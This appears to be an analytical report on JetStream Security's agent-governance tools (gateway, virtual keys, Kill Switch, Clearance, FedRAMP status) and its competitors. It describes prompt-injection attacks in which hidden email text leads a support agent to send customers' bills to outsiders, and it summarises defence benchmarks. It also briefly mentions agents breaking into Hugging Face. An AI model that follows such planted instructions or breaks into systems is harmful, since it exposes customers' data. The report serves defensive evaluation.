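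With exact rules, the number of false alarms depends mostly on how often legitimate work changes, not on the number of runs. If the telephone company had 90 agents and each got two legitimate but unapproved changes a month, the rules would produce 180 unnecessary alerts a month, or about six a day, compared with 2,000 a day from the statistical detector. This assumes that the software raises one alert per change, even if the change affects thousands of runs, and that the baseline already covers rare tasks such as year-end corrections.

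Exact rules can do worse than guesswork if the baseline is wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard whose rules are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. On one benchmark, the rules would have stopped at least one call in 76.2% of harmless runs, compared with 72.6% of attacks. The rules worked as written, but the permissions didn't fit the work, and the agent usually lacked authority for the blocked call. According to the paper, this is to be expected where agents may only read data.

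An exact rule could even catch a bill sent to the wrong customer. The telephone company could require that a bill go only to the customer it belongs to, and its logs already contain the bill number, the customer and the recipient. But the software would have to compare those values within each run to enforce the rule, and none of the six triggers does that.

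## How agents are authorised, charged for and stopped

JetStream's gateway checks an agent's calls to models and tools and can block a request before it runs, whereas a drift alert arrives afterwards. Agents connect to the gateway with keys that work nowhere else. A company can also use these keys to shut an agent down and work out how much it costs.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request. When a support agent requests a customer's record, its credential shows that the request comes from the account support-07. Authorisation determines what that account may do, so support-07 might be allowed to read the record but not delete it. Least privilege is the principle of granting no more permissions than the job needs. Attribution means finding out afterwards which agent did something, such as deleting a record, and on whose behalf.

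An agent can pass the first two checks and still do harm. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. An email to the telephone company might contain hidden text telling the agent to send other people's bills to an outside address. The agent's credential is genuine and its account is allowed to send email, so loose permissions would let the bills go out. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), which describes a research system for agent permissions, points out that such an attacker doesn't need to break through any authorization check, because redirecting an agent that already has access is enough. The defence is to make each permission narrow and check it at every action.

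### Three identities and a virtual key

*The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026), a white paper from JetStream Security, lists three identities behind every agent's work: the person who asked for the action, the agent that carries it out, and the person who owns the agent. A component called the Identity Broker links them. If a billing clerk named Tom asks the support agent to resend a bill, the record should show Tom, the agent (support-07) and its owner, Maria Lopez. If the wrong bill went out, the company would know who made the request, which agent acted on it, and who has to fix that agent.

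When an agent uses a person's login, the log doesn't show which of them acted. ZITADEL, which makes login software, gives the example of a log that records "John Smith" deleting a file. Either Smith or an agent using his key could have deleted it.

Tom's identity should also affect what the agent may do for him. JetStream Security says on its platform page that it applies the requester's permissions to each request. If Tom isn't allowed to see payment histories, he shouldn't be able to get them by asking an agent that is.

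The chain is weaker when no employee starts the work. A customer's email usually sets off the support agent, but the customer has no account in the telephone company's identity system, and someone else may have sent the email. JetStream's white paper doesn't explain who then fills the first place in the chain. This gap matters because an attacker would hide instructions in an outsider's email.

Agents normally reach a model with a secret key from the model's provider, and several agents often share one. JetStream's Key Broker keeps the real key in a vault and issues each agent a virtual key instead. Weisman's *Burt has a key problem. Make sure that you don't* compares this to a hotel, where the master key stays in the back office and each guest gets a card that opens certain doors for a certain time. The front desk can cancel one card without changing any locks. The company can also replace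 the real key at any time, because no agent holds a copy.

A thief who can reach JetStream's gateway may be able to use a stolen virtual key within its limits until somebody cancels it, and people can be slow to notice. Weisman therefore goes too far in calling a stolen key "worthless" because it works only inside JetStream's system. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a key stolen in March 2026. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the thieves used up $600,000 worth of model credits. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they had three weeks to do it. A spending limit on the key would have reduced the damage even with nobody watching, which seems a better argument for virtual keys than the claim that a stolen one has no value.

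The vault also puts all the real keys in one place, so a break-in there would be worse than the loss of any single key. KPMG cites a March 2026 report that hackers had compromised the software package of LiteLLM, which JetStream names as another gateway. KPMG advises businesses to vet such packages, and customers have as much reason to vet JetStream's.

### One request through the gateway

JetStream lists the gateway's checks without giving their order. For the support agent's request to read customer 48213's record, a natural order would be:

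1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway with its virtual key.
2. The gateway looks up the key. If the key is valid, it identifies the agent, the owner and, where there is one, the employee who asked.
3. The gateway compares the call with the approved Blueprint: this server, this tool, and details such as the fields requested.
4. It inspects the content of the call, for instance for a password that shouldn't be there.
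5. It swaps the virtual key for the real credential and forwards the call to the customer-records server.
6. It inspects the record that comes back, logs the exchange and returns the result to the agent.

Authentication happens at step 2 and authorization at step 3. Attribution has to come from the log in step 6, because the model provider's records may show the same real key for every agent behind the gateway.

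These checks can be fast if they consist of fixed rules. Each step of Suresh and Gao's permission check took a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds, while a model takes seconds to answer. Asking a second AI model to approve each call takes far longer.

### Checking a server and its tools

At step 5 the gateway hands the call to an MCP server, which is often a program written by strangers. *JetStream Announces Verified MCP Governance Layer for Enterprise AI Agents*, a press release issued ahead of a security conference in August 2026, describes a catalogue that includes more than 100 servers JetStream has examined. The company traces how data moves through each server's code and looks for leaked credentials, disguised malware and "Unicode smuggling", which hides instructions in characters that people can't see. It fixes the problems it finds and attaches a cryptographic record so that customers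 can confirm they are running the copy JetStream examined.

This would probably have helped against the altered Postmark connector, whose publisher released 15 clean versions and then one that secretly copied every email to an outside address. A business running a checked copy of the fifteenth version would not have received the sixteenth until JetStream had examined it, and a scan of data flows should find that address in the code. But the catalogue also includes unverified servers, so a listing apparently doesn't prove that JetStream has checked the server.

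The cryptographic record also can't show what a server on someone else's computer is running today. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) tested this problem in a local simulation. Checking the server only at connection blocked none of six kinds of later misuse, such as slipping an extra step into a chain of tool calls. The paper's method, which checks the server again at each call, blocked all six and let every harmless task through. It raised the time within which 95% of requests finished from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. JetStream inspects each call at its gateway, but inspecting the traffic doesn't confirm which program produced it.

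Administrators can also switch off a single tool, such as the delete tool on the customer-records server. A gateway can enforce this even if the model does not follow its instructions. It can either remove the tool from the list that the server gives the agent, so that the tool's description never reaches the model, or leave the tool listed and refuse any call to it.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of ways to restrict a model's tool calls. When instructions to the model were the only restriction, 48.5% to 68.5% of calls were unauthorized. When the instructions included a list of permitted tools, the rate was 4% to 37%. It fell to zero when a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the server's list.

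Switching tools on or off doesn't prevent the misuse of a tool that has to stay on, such as email. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested a guard on 285 improper requests, tightening its permissions in four steps. Permission by tool alone stopped 31 requests. Adding a rule about where sensitive values may come from stopped another 23, checking the stage of the work stopped 113 more, and limiting the number of uses stopped a further 113. Five still got through. The test deliberately included requests that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier one, so the proportions mean little, but most of the improper requests used a tool the agent was supposed to have.

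### Clearance and the blind copy

On 2 September 2026 JetStream Security announced Clearance, which it calls a "reasoning engine" for deciding whether an agent's next action should run. Clearance works at the gateway and bases its decision on who is making the request, which approved design covers the request, which tools it uses and what the call would do.

The company's example is close to the support agent's job. An agent is allowed to read a customer's record, prepare an attachment and send an email. If it then adds a blind copy to an outside address, which the customer can't see, Clearance stops the email. JetStream says this works because Clearance evaluates the sequence of calls rather than each call in isolation. The blind copy is visible in the last call alone, but the earlier calls help show whether it is a concern, as it may be if the email contains someone's bill rather than a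 newsletter.

But some outside copies of bills are legitimate. The telephone company might, for example, pay an archiving firm to store its correspondence and send the firm a blind copy of every bill. The agent's calls would look just like the theft in JetStream's example, and a ban on outside blind copies would stop every bill. This case is easy to fix by adding the archiving firm's address to a list of approved ones.

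It is harder if customer 48213 wants a copy to go to an accountant, since nobody can list every customer's accountant in advance. A rule could instead compare the recipients with the customer's record. Let *R* be the set of everyone who would receive the email, including blind copies, *A*(*c*) the addresses that the company has verified for the customer *c* to whom the bill belongs, and *L* the company's own approved list. Then the gateway allows the email only if:

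*R* ⊆ *A*(*c*) ∪ *L*

The archive's address is allowed because it is in *L*, and the accountant's is allowed once the company has verified it. The rule would stop a message to an attacker's address, which is in neither set, and a bill addressed to the wrong customer. JetStream says its policies can apply to a call's individual parameters, which would include the recipient field, but it doesn't say whether a policy can compare that field with a customer's record.

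Even this rule fails if the attacker gets an address into the record. Li, Cao and Xiao had the same problem. All five improper requests that got past their guard came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking the number's source could not help, because the number came from the user. The researchers call this an intrinsic limitation, and it is a serious one for an agent that takes its requests from strangers' emails.

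### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

JetStream doesn't explain in its announcement how much of Clearance's decision comes from fixed rules and how much from an AI model. It is probably a mixture. The word "reasoning" and the remark that an added blind copy has a "high correlation" with data theft suggest a model, while versioned designs and permissions on single parameters suggest rules. A buyer should ask about the balance, because rules and models fail differently. A rule gives the same answer every time, but it may block a legitimate request that its author didn't foresee. A model can consider the accountant's case on its merits, but the attacker's text may mislead it too if it reads it.

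The best available comparison supports combining fixed rules with an AI model's judgement. In one of Li, Cao and Xiao's tests, 45.4% of attacks succeeded against an agent with no protection. Having an AI model judge every call cut this to 7.0%, but the work took 3.6 times as long. The researchers' system applies fixed rules and consults a model only when a step looks legitimate but the rules don't cover it. With this system, 5.1% of attacks succeeded and the work took 1.8 times as long as with no protection.

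They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the rules on the details of a call, such as the recipient, successful attacks rose to 24.0%, so these rules provided much of the security. Without the model's help on steps the rules didn't cover, attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack, down from 44.3%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) similarly uses fixed code to audit each call and a reasoning model to handle the cases the code escalates.

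Before Clearance, other products already claimed to decide whether an agent should send a request, although Rajamani said in the announcement that nothing in customers' systems could tell them this. In June 2026, Iron Gorilla announced the general release of a platform that checks every agent action against company policy before it runs. HashiCorp's Vault software, which stores secrets, can also authorise each request an agent makes to it. Clearance may be better than these at judging sequences of actions.

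JetStream promised general availability "this fall", and its own copy of the announcement still gave that date on 19 October. No public notice of a general release is known as of 5 December, but autumn has a little over two weeks left, so the company isn't late yet. Phipps told Alspach in October that JetStream can already "say 'yes' and 'no' to agents" as they request access. The article doesn't mention Clearance, though, and he may have meant the basic gateway, which can refuse requests without it.

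### What permission systems achieve in tests

JetStream's announcement includes no test results for Clearance, so the closest evidence comes from research systems with a similar function. Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. They count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

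*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has an AI model write a short list of permitted tool calls for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes wider permissions. One of those recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which could lead the model to propose permission to send email as well.

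Progent's safeguard is a mathematical check on every proposed change. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The model can remove permissions without asking, but adding any requires approval from a person or a setting. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo test needed approval, which helps because people readily approve requests when they see a lot of them. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent. With Progent, they succeeded 1.0% of the time in the worst case, where every request was approved automatically, and never with a careful human reviewer.

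CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is stricter. One model writes a program to carry out the user's request and never reads untrusted material, while a second, quarantined model reads that material and can't call tools. Labels record where each piece of data came from, and other short programs use them to allow or refuse each tool call. Because the first model writes its program before seeing any results, it has to know what format they will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to groups of agents, found that agents were reasonably useful only after the researchers added a full description of each tool's output. At the telephone company, someone would have to describe every field the customer-records server returns.

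According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's rules also cover only one moment at a time. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of events. JetStream claims that Clearance has the same advantage over checks on single calls.

This table gives results on AgentDojo:

| System | Tested by | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
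| Progent | Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% → above 5.1% | About 13 points fewer completed |
| AgentCap | Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 points fewer |
| AgentCap | Suresh and Gao | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points fewer |
| CaMeL | Li, Cao and Xiao | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | Down 23.2% |
| ToolFence | Li, Cao and Xiao | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 2.0 points fewer |

Permission systems clearly stop most of these attacks. How much useful work they prevent is less certain, because each system does best when its inventors test it. Progent reduced useful work by almost nothing in tests by Shi and colleagues, but by about 13 points in tests by Suresh and Gao. Suresh and Gao found that Progent's automatically written policies often allowed only the values the model had anticipated, and so blocked legitimate calls. They wrote the policies for AgentCap themselves after reading the task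 descriptions, which a company can't do for work it hasn't thought of yet.

CaMeL was also slow, at 81.7 seconds per task in Li, Cao and Xiao's test. The unprotected agent took 6.3 seconds and ToolFence 10.3.

A permission system enforces only what its policy covers. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls, and on AgentDojo it blocked nearly every attack that the benchmark counts. One attack that got through emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid. The benchmark also didn't count some harm. With one model, the agent carried out deletions the attacker had ordered in nine cases, and in the banking tasks attackers diverted payments to people the user had paid before. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent,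 whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

Progent and ToolFence write new permissions for each task, while JetStream approves a Blueprint for a whole workflow. For a buyer whose agent only sends bills, the two approaches are nearly equivalent. But a general office assistant might need the payroll files on Monday and a customer's contract on Tuesday, and a Blueprint that covers both days' work would allow access to both on either day. SANS notes that fixed permissions can't meet an agent's changing needs without granting too much access. JetStream advertises "just-in-time" authorization, which could reduce this difference if it does limit an agent to its current task.

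### Whether guardrails are brittle

In the same October interview, Phipps called guardrails "very brittle", though he granted that they have some value. Guardrails are usually instructions that tell a model how to behave and filters that screen what it reads or writes. JetStream sells an alternative, so the remark is partly a sales argument, but a good deal of evidence supports it.

Instructions alone did badly in the test of tool lists that *Subjects, Not Authors* cites. Filters often fail on unfamiliar attacks. Shi and colleagues found that three prompt-injection detectors all missed many attacks on AgentDojo and raised many false alarms. In Li, Cao and Xiao's tests, two detectors let through 9.2% and 8.3% of attacks on AgentDojo. The same detectors let through 65.1% and 63.4% on AgentLAB, a harder benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over several records.

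It is less fair to models trained to resist such attacks. In Shi and colleagues' test, with no outside protection, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against a Meta model trained specifically to resist them. Adding Progent cut both rates to 0.5% or less, so the two kinds of defence work well together. *Subjects, Not Authors* also cites a report in which a developer's usual instructions and surrounding software made a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems. Harm is still possible with these measures in place.

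Permission systems can fail too. On AgentLAB, ToolFence still let through 29.4% of attacks with one model and 38.3% with another. The attackers scattered instructions over several records to make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad. If Clearance relies on a model to judge sequences, some of Phipps's criticism may apply to JetStream's own product.

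### The Kill Switch

JetStream's AI Kill Switch stops an agent completely. An administrator opens the agent's Blueprint page, which shows what the agent can reach, and disables the agent. This revokes the agent's entitlement, the permission its virtual key carries. Since every call to a model or an MCP server needs a valid entitlement, the gateway refuses the agent's next request. Other agents keep running because they have their own keys. The administrator can restore the agent later, and the software records who stopped or restarted it and when.

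With a shared key, the company would have had to either leave the bad agent running or cut off every agent that used the key. The Kill Switch is a simple improvement on that, because most of the work is in giving each agent its own key.

The switch can't undo what an agent has already done. If the support agent sends a bill to the wrong person every ten seconds and someone notices after 15 minutes, the switch can prevent further bills, but 90 have already gone. It may also stop the agent halfway through a job, such as after it has refunded a customer but before it has recorded the refund. JetStream notes in its white paper that the EU's AI Act requires a way to bring high-risk systems to a "safe halt", but whether a sudden stop is safe depends on the job.

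The switch also can't stop anything that bypasses the gateway. Shi and colleagues found this limit in their own system, Progent. When it runs as a separate checkpoint, it can't control tools built into the agent. Similarly, an agent that has found a password in a file could log in to a database directly, and disabling its virtual key would not close that connection. A customer can't route traffic from agents on outside business platforms through the gateway, so those agents need a switch on the platforms themselves.

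Another possible gap is that a helper might keep working on a stopped agent's last request. If the support agent has asked a second agent to prepare attachments, the second agent has its own entitlement, and JetStream Security stresses that the switch affects only one agent. In AgentCap, an agent can lend a helper part of its authority, and the gateway checks every link in the chain of delegation before each call, so revoking the first agent's permission also stops the helper. JetStream says its authorization travels with the work from one agent to the next, but it doesn't explain in its white paper whether stopping one agent also stops the next.

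JetStream also leaves the decision to stop an agent to people and writes that "nothing happens on its own". This prevents software from shutting down a useful agent by mistake, but a harmful agent can keep running until someone acts. AgentCap shows how stopping an agent could be automated. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal action multiplies the score by 0.7. Three in a row reduce it to about 0.27, below the threshold of 0.3, and the system revokes all the agent's permissions. After even a single refusal, an agent needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. An innocent agent that kept asking for something its policy had left out would lose its permissions just as quickly as a hijacked one.

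JetStream's switch cuts off one customer's agent and leaves the model running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would instead let the government order a company to shut down an AI model, according to DW.

### What the keys show about spending

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. When several agents share a key, the provider's bill may show only their total. If each agent has its own virtual key, the gateway can count that agent's tokens and assign the cost to an agent, a workflow and an owner.

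Suppose Model A costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the support agent reads 6,000 tokens and writes 500 to send one bill. Each bill costs 1.2 cents for reading and 0.5 cents for writing, a total of 1.7 cents. At 900 bills a day, the agent spends $15.30 daily and $459 in a 30-day month, within a budget of $500.

Suppose a fault makes the agent repeat each job ten times. It spends $153 a day and uses up the budget early on the fourth day. If it shared a key with four similar agents and nobody intervened, the five would cost $6,426 that month instead of $2,295, and nothing would show which agent was responsible. Separate keys would show within days that it was Lopez's agent. A hard limit would stop the spending at $500, but it would also stop work on the bills, so Lopez might prefer a warning at $400 and time to find the fault.

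JetStream is inconsistent about whether it provides a hard limit. It says on its platform page that the software "enforces budgets and rate limits", which sounds automatic. In its Kill Switch white paper, it promises finance chiefs a "hard cap" but describes an owner disabling the agent after it has exceeded its budget. Relying on a person to stop the spending can be expensive. TechRadar reports that one developer revoked a stolen Google key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google's billing data lagged. A gateway that counts tokens as they pass through could avoid that delay, provided it refuses the next call automatically.

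As evidence of the danger, JetStream cites a developer whose stolen key for Gemini, Google's AI model, was used to run up $82,314 in charges in about 48 hours. It credits The Register, and a KPMG footnote lists such a story, "Dev stunned by $82K Gemini API key bill after theft", dated 3 March 2026. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* dates the charges to 11 and 12 February. Tom's Hardware traces the amount to a Reddit post by the victim, whose company normally spent $180 a month. The victim was hoping that Google would waive the bill, and may not have had to pay it.

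The case is also a poor example of how a single agent can overspend, which is what JetStream uses it to illustrate, because a thief used a stolen key and no agent had gone wrong. Disabling an agent at JetStream's gateway would not have stopped someone who was calling Google directly. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum about a $14,000 bill, the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop likewise points out that limits inside an app don't restrict a thief who has a valid key and bypasses the app.

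A virtual key would have helped if the thief had taken the real key from an agent, but many of the exposed Google keys had nothing to do with agents. According to ThaiCERT, developers had put them in public web pages to identify a project for billing, and the keys gained access to Gemini when someone later switched it on for the same project. A company that gives every agent a virtual key could still have an old key like that on its website. To prevent this kind of theft, the company would have to find the old key and restrict what it can do.

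Theft of model access is common enough to justify better keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges and underground markets for stolen credentials. Customers also seem to want the cost controls for everyday use. Phipps told Alspach that every customer uses them, though nobody runs JetStream only for them.

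## Customers, competitors and the company's record since the round

Phipps's remark that every customer uses the cost controls doesn't include the number of customers. As of 5 December 2026, nine months after the round, there is no known public record of a named customer, a revenue figure, an independent test of the product or a later funding round. Most of the evidence of success comes from people who benefit if JetStream does well, though some have much more at stake than others.

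### Who says the product is selling

JetStream's claims have grown stronger over the year. In March, it told Nolan that small fintech firms, global banks and airlines were strongly interested. In May, it repeated its launch claim to be "already working with" Fortune 500 organizations, which could mean anything from a free trial to a signed contract. By October, Rajamani told Alspach that the company could close "very large deals with Fortune 500 accounts" with its partners' help, but he didn't say how many or how large.

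Many companies refuse to let security suppliers name them, partly because attackers would learn which products they use, so the lack of names doesn't count heavily against JetStream. But claims of unnamed Fortune 500 customers are common in this market. Reco, a start-up with a similar product, makes one in its profile on the Cloud Security Alliance's website.

The best evidence of sales comes from GuidePoint Security, a Virginia company that sells and installs other companies' security products. Mark Thornberry, its chief business officer, told Alspach that GuidePoint has closed several deals with JetStream and works with it in most regions of the US. GuidePoint earns money when it sells JetStream's software, so Thornberry's view that JetStream has "as good a shot" as anyone at becoming the next great security company is partly a sales pitch. The closed deals are more informative, because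 GuidePoint can sell many other products and probably wouldn't spend its sales staff's time on one that customers didn't want.

Rajamani said resellers usually take a year or two to become this interested in a new company. Their interest may be a good sign for JetStream, but it shows only that they expect to sell the product. Renewals would show whether customers found it useful, but it is too early for many of those, since a one-year contract signed at the March launch would not come up for renewal until March 2027.

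JetStream's only public price is on Amazon's cloud marketplace. AWS's listing, *JetStream Enterprise AI Visibility & Governance Platform*, offered a one-month contract for $1,200 and had no customer reviews at the end of May 2026. At $14,400 a year per customer, JetStream would need about 70 customers to reach $1 million in annual revenue. Large companies usually negotiate their own terms, so the listing is a poor guide to what they would pay. The lack of reviews isn't very informative either, because big customers rarely post them.

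The listing may be more useful as a cheap way to try the software, because a customer who cancels within 30 days gets a refund as credits, less any fees. There is no refund after that. A security team could use the 30 days to check how many of its known agents the software finds.

### Awards and partner programs

On 27 May JetStream announced that it was on the 2026 InfraRed 100, a list of promising private infrastructure companies compiled by Redpoint, JetStream's lead investor. Rajamani said the listing "validates what we're hearing from the market", but it adds almost no new evidence because Redpoint had already shown its opinion of JetStream by investing.

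JetStream Security reports that in August the venture firm Madrona put it on the 2026 Intelligent Applications 40, a list of leading private AI companies. The listing carries a little more weight because Madrona isn't among the investors JetStream has announced. But a venture firm's list reflects what investors find promising, not whether software catches a misbehaving agent.

JetStream also joined Inception, a start-up program run by the chip company Nvidia, in July. JetStream says membership brings technical and sales support. The support may help the company grow, but membership isn't an endorsement of the product's accuracy.

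### What the FedRAMP certification covers

JetStream's most substantial outside credential is a US government security certification. On 22 July the company announced that its platform had achieved "FedRAMP Class D (High) Certification" through Game Warden, a hosting platform run by the software company Second Front. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sets the security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use. According to the announcement, the certification involves more than 400 security controls.

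The double name reflects a rule change. FedScoop reports that FedRAMP is replacing its low, moderate and high levels with classes A to D, where D is the highest, and that providers could adopt the new rules from 4 July 2026 and must follow them from 1 January 2027.

FedRAMP calls its Marketplace, a public catalogue, "the authoritative place to confirm" a designation. It lists Game Warden with a Class D (High) certification dating from 12 August 2025 and four authorizations, the letters in which agencies accept a service for their own use. FedRAMP names the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the military buy commercial technology, as one of the bodies that has authorized Game Warden.

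No separate listing for JetStream is known. The nearest available copy of the FedRAMP product list dates from May, two months before the announcement, so it can't show whether JetStream had its own listing by then. A separate listing matters because FedRAMP's *Brand Guidance for Cloud Service Providers* allows a company to call a product "FedRAMP Certified" only if an active Marketplace listing names it.

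The explanation may lie in how JetStream obtained the certification. Second Front's *2F Game Warden for FedRAMP Solution Brief* (2026) offers software companies three routes:

- **Inherit:** the company runs its software on Game Warden and relies on Second Front's existing authorization. It doesn't need a government sponsor.
- **Own:** the company gets its own authorization and Marketplace listing, for which it needs a sponsor.
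- **Prove:** the company shows that it meets equivalent requirements, without a formal government review.

JetStream hasn't said which route it took, but the first seems most likely. It named no sponsoring agency in its announcement, and it was certified just over a year after its founding. Second Front says the usual process takes more than 24 months and $3 million, while its own can take about 90 days. When the AI company Cohere obtained certification through Game Warden in May, a statement carried by Business Wire credited an "inherited authorization model". But the route isn't certain, because TrackVia, another Game Warden customer, has its own entry in FedRAMP's list.

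Inheritance is a legitimate arrangement that includes an assessment. Second Front manages the underlying servers and their monitoring, which the government has already reviewed. According to Second Front, the software company remains responsible for its code, access rules and data handling, and an assessor checks those parts. A 2026 Second Front article names JetStream among its Class D customers. That confirms the relationship, though JetStream paid Second Front to get it certified.

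JetStream Security's *Authorized. Audited. Accountable* offers federal agencies the full set of security documents through the Marketplace or on request. Agencies should ask which features the certification covers. The July announcement lists the Manifest, Blueprints, drift detection and the tools for managing identities and keys, but not the Kill Switch, released five days later, or Clearance, announced in September.

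### What the certification leaves untested

FedRAMP examines whether a cloud service protects the information that customers put into it. This matters for JetStream because its vault holds the real keys to a customer's AI models, and its logs may contain private data. Certification would give a federal agency some assurance that outsiders couldn't easily steal private data from JetStream's logs.

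It wouldn't show whether JetStream's software detects when the support agent queries the financial accounts, or stops the agent from sending a bill to the wrong person. A very secure service could still have a drift detector that misses nearly everything.

FedRAMP warns that a class shows how much assurance information a provider supplies, "not the level of security or protection provided". JetStream Security says in a blog post that it sought High because the stricter rating lets customers govern a far greater range of AI systems. That is partly right, since FedRAMP presumes that a Class D service is adequate for most agency systems, including the most sensitive ones it covers. But each agency still has to decide whether the service suits its own data and purpose.

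JetStream argues that banks and hospitals increasingly want this certification too. Carahsoft, which distributes technology to government, says in *Jetstream Security Solutions for the Public Sector* that the certified version runs on AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. If JetStream runs its commercial version elsewhere, the certification may not cover the copy that holds a bank's keys, so a private buyer should check that it would get the same service.

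Commercial buyers are more familiar with SOC 2, an auditor's report on a supplier's security. A Type I report assesses the design of the supplier's controls on a single date, while a Type II report tests whether they worked over several months. According to Carahsoft's page, JetStream has a Type I report and is pursuing a Type II.

According to its public-sector page, JetStream keeps records in "hot storage", where staff can search them immediately, for 15 days by default, and customers can ask for longer. In the earlier example, the support agent had been reading payment histories for six weeks before anyone noticed. With the default setting, investigators could immediately search only about the last two weeks of that activity. A customer that expects misuse to go unnoticed for weeks should pay for longer storage or copy the records elsewhere.

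### The argument for an independent supplier

Federal agencies and private companies could get much of this software from firms they already use, so JetStream has to give them a reason to add another supplier. One reason is coverage of agents from different vendors. The telephone company, for example, might use Microsoft's assistant in its offices, Anthropic's models for programming and a support agent that it built itself. Each vendor can see its own part, but if the support agent passes a customer's record to an agent on another platform, neither vendor may see the whole chain. An independent supplier that collects records from both might be able to see all of it.

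The other reason is conflict of interest, an argument JetStream makes about the AI laboratories in particular. In its description of a webinar it held in October, the company contrasts the labs' assurances that they can contain their models with the incidents the labs have published, and adds that "no rule nor regulator can pull the switch inside your environment".

A model provider has some reason to be less vigilant than its customer. If the support agent's fault, which makes it repeat every job ten times, goes unnoticed for a month, the provider collects $4,590 instead of $459. The provider may lose the customer over the bill, so it doesn't want this to happen often, but the customer has a much stronger reason to catch the fault early. The customer could also reasonably want its own record of what an agent did in case of a dispute with the agent's maker.

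The labs' published incidents are weaker support for JetStream than the webinar suggests. We know about many of them because the labs disclosed them, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A lab could also be bad at preventing a powerful model from escaping a test and still sell good tools for preventing a billing agent from reading the wrong database, because these are different jobs.

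JetStream is also less independent than it sounds. For agents whose traffic bypasses its gateway, it relies on the platform's own records, so the vendor it is supposed to check supplies the evidence. JetStream's backers also have interests of their own. CrowdStrike and Okta have rival products or plans, and Google agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz, Rappaport's company, for $32 billion. As far as outsiders know, none of them controls JetStream, but it doesn't fully meet the needs of a buyer who wants a supplier with no ties to the big platforms.

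### What the larger companies already have

Established firms have a simpler argument: companies already use their products. Microsoft runs the login systems, office software and cloud servers of many of the companies JetStream wants as customers. These companies may only need to change a setting in software they already pay for to give an agent an account. To use JetStream, they have to approve a new supplier, connect their systems and trust another company with their credentials.

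In May, FedRAMP's records listed 36 authorizations for CrowdStrike's Falcon platform for government, which gives a rough idea of how large this advantage can be. An agency that already uses Falcon has done much of the work of approving CrowdStrike, and could find it easier to add another CrowdStrike product than to approve JetStream from scratch.

The larger firms are also extending their products beyond their own agents. In November 2025, Microsoft announced Agent 365, a registry and control panel for a company's agents, including some built with other vendors' tools. This weakens JetStream's coverage argument, although JetStream can still claim to treat every vendor alike.

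When Nolan brought up possible competition from Microsoft, Google and the AI labs, Phipps replied that everybody should focus on governance because "everybody has risk". That is a reason to buy governance software, but not to choose JetStream's over a competitor's.

Companies can also build their own system for governing agents. Rajamani told Alspach that many businesses have been trying to do this with separate tools and free components. A company with good engineers might reasonably continue, but one with hundreds of agents and few engineers might prefer a finished product.

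### How the rival products differ

In the prompt injection described earlier, hidden text in a stranger's email tricks the support agent into sending out other people's bills. Each competing product controls a different part of that process, so each would have a different opportunity to stop the attack.

CrowdStrike's AI Detection and Response (AIDR) inspects what goes into and comes out of AI models and can block dangerous exchanges. It has the best chance of stopping an attack when the agent first reads the email, because it may detect the hidden instruction then. If it misses the instruction, the resulting email may look fairly ordinary. CrowdStrike can also draw on Falcon, which already runs on its customers' laptops and servers.

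Microsoft's strength is controlling the agent's account. Its Entra system can suspend the account, support-07, or limit what it can reach. But the support agent needs permission to read bills and send email, so those limits alone wouldn't stop this attack. Microsoft has also released a gateway, which could block the email if someone had written a suitable rule.

Reco is the most similar to JetStream's Blueprints. According to its profile, it uses a graph of people, agents, applications and permissions to map a company's agents, show what they can access and detect policy violations. With it, the telephone company might learn in advance that an agent that reads strangers' emails can also open every customer's bill.

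Arcjet is a newer entrant in this market. *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production* (Riley, 2026) reported its launch in September. As the headline suggests, Arcjet focuses on agents already in production.

| Supplier | What it mainly controls | Where it works | Best chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
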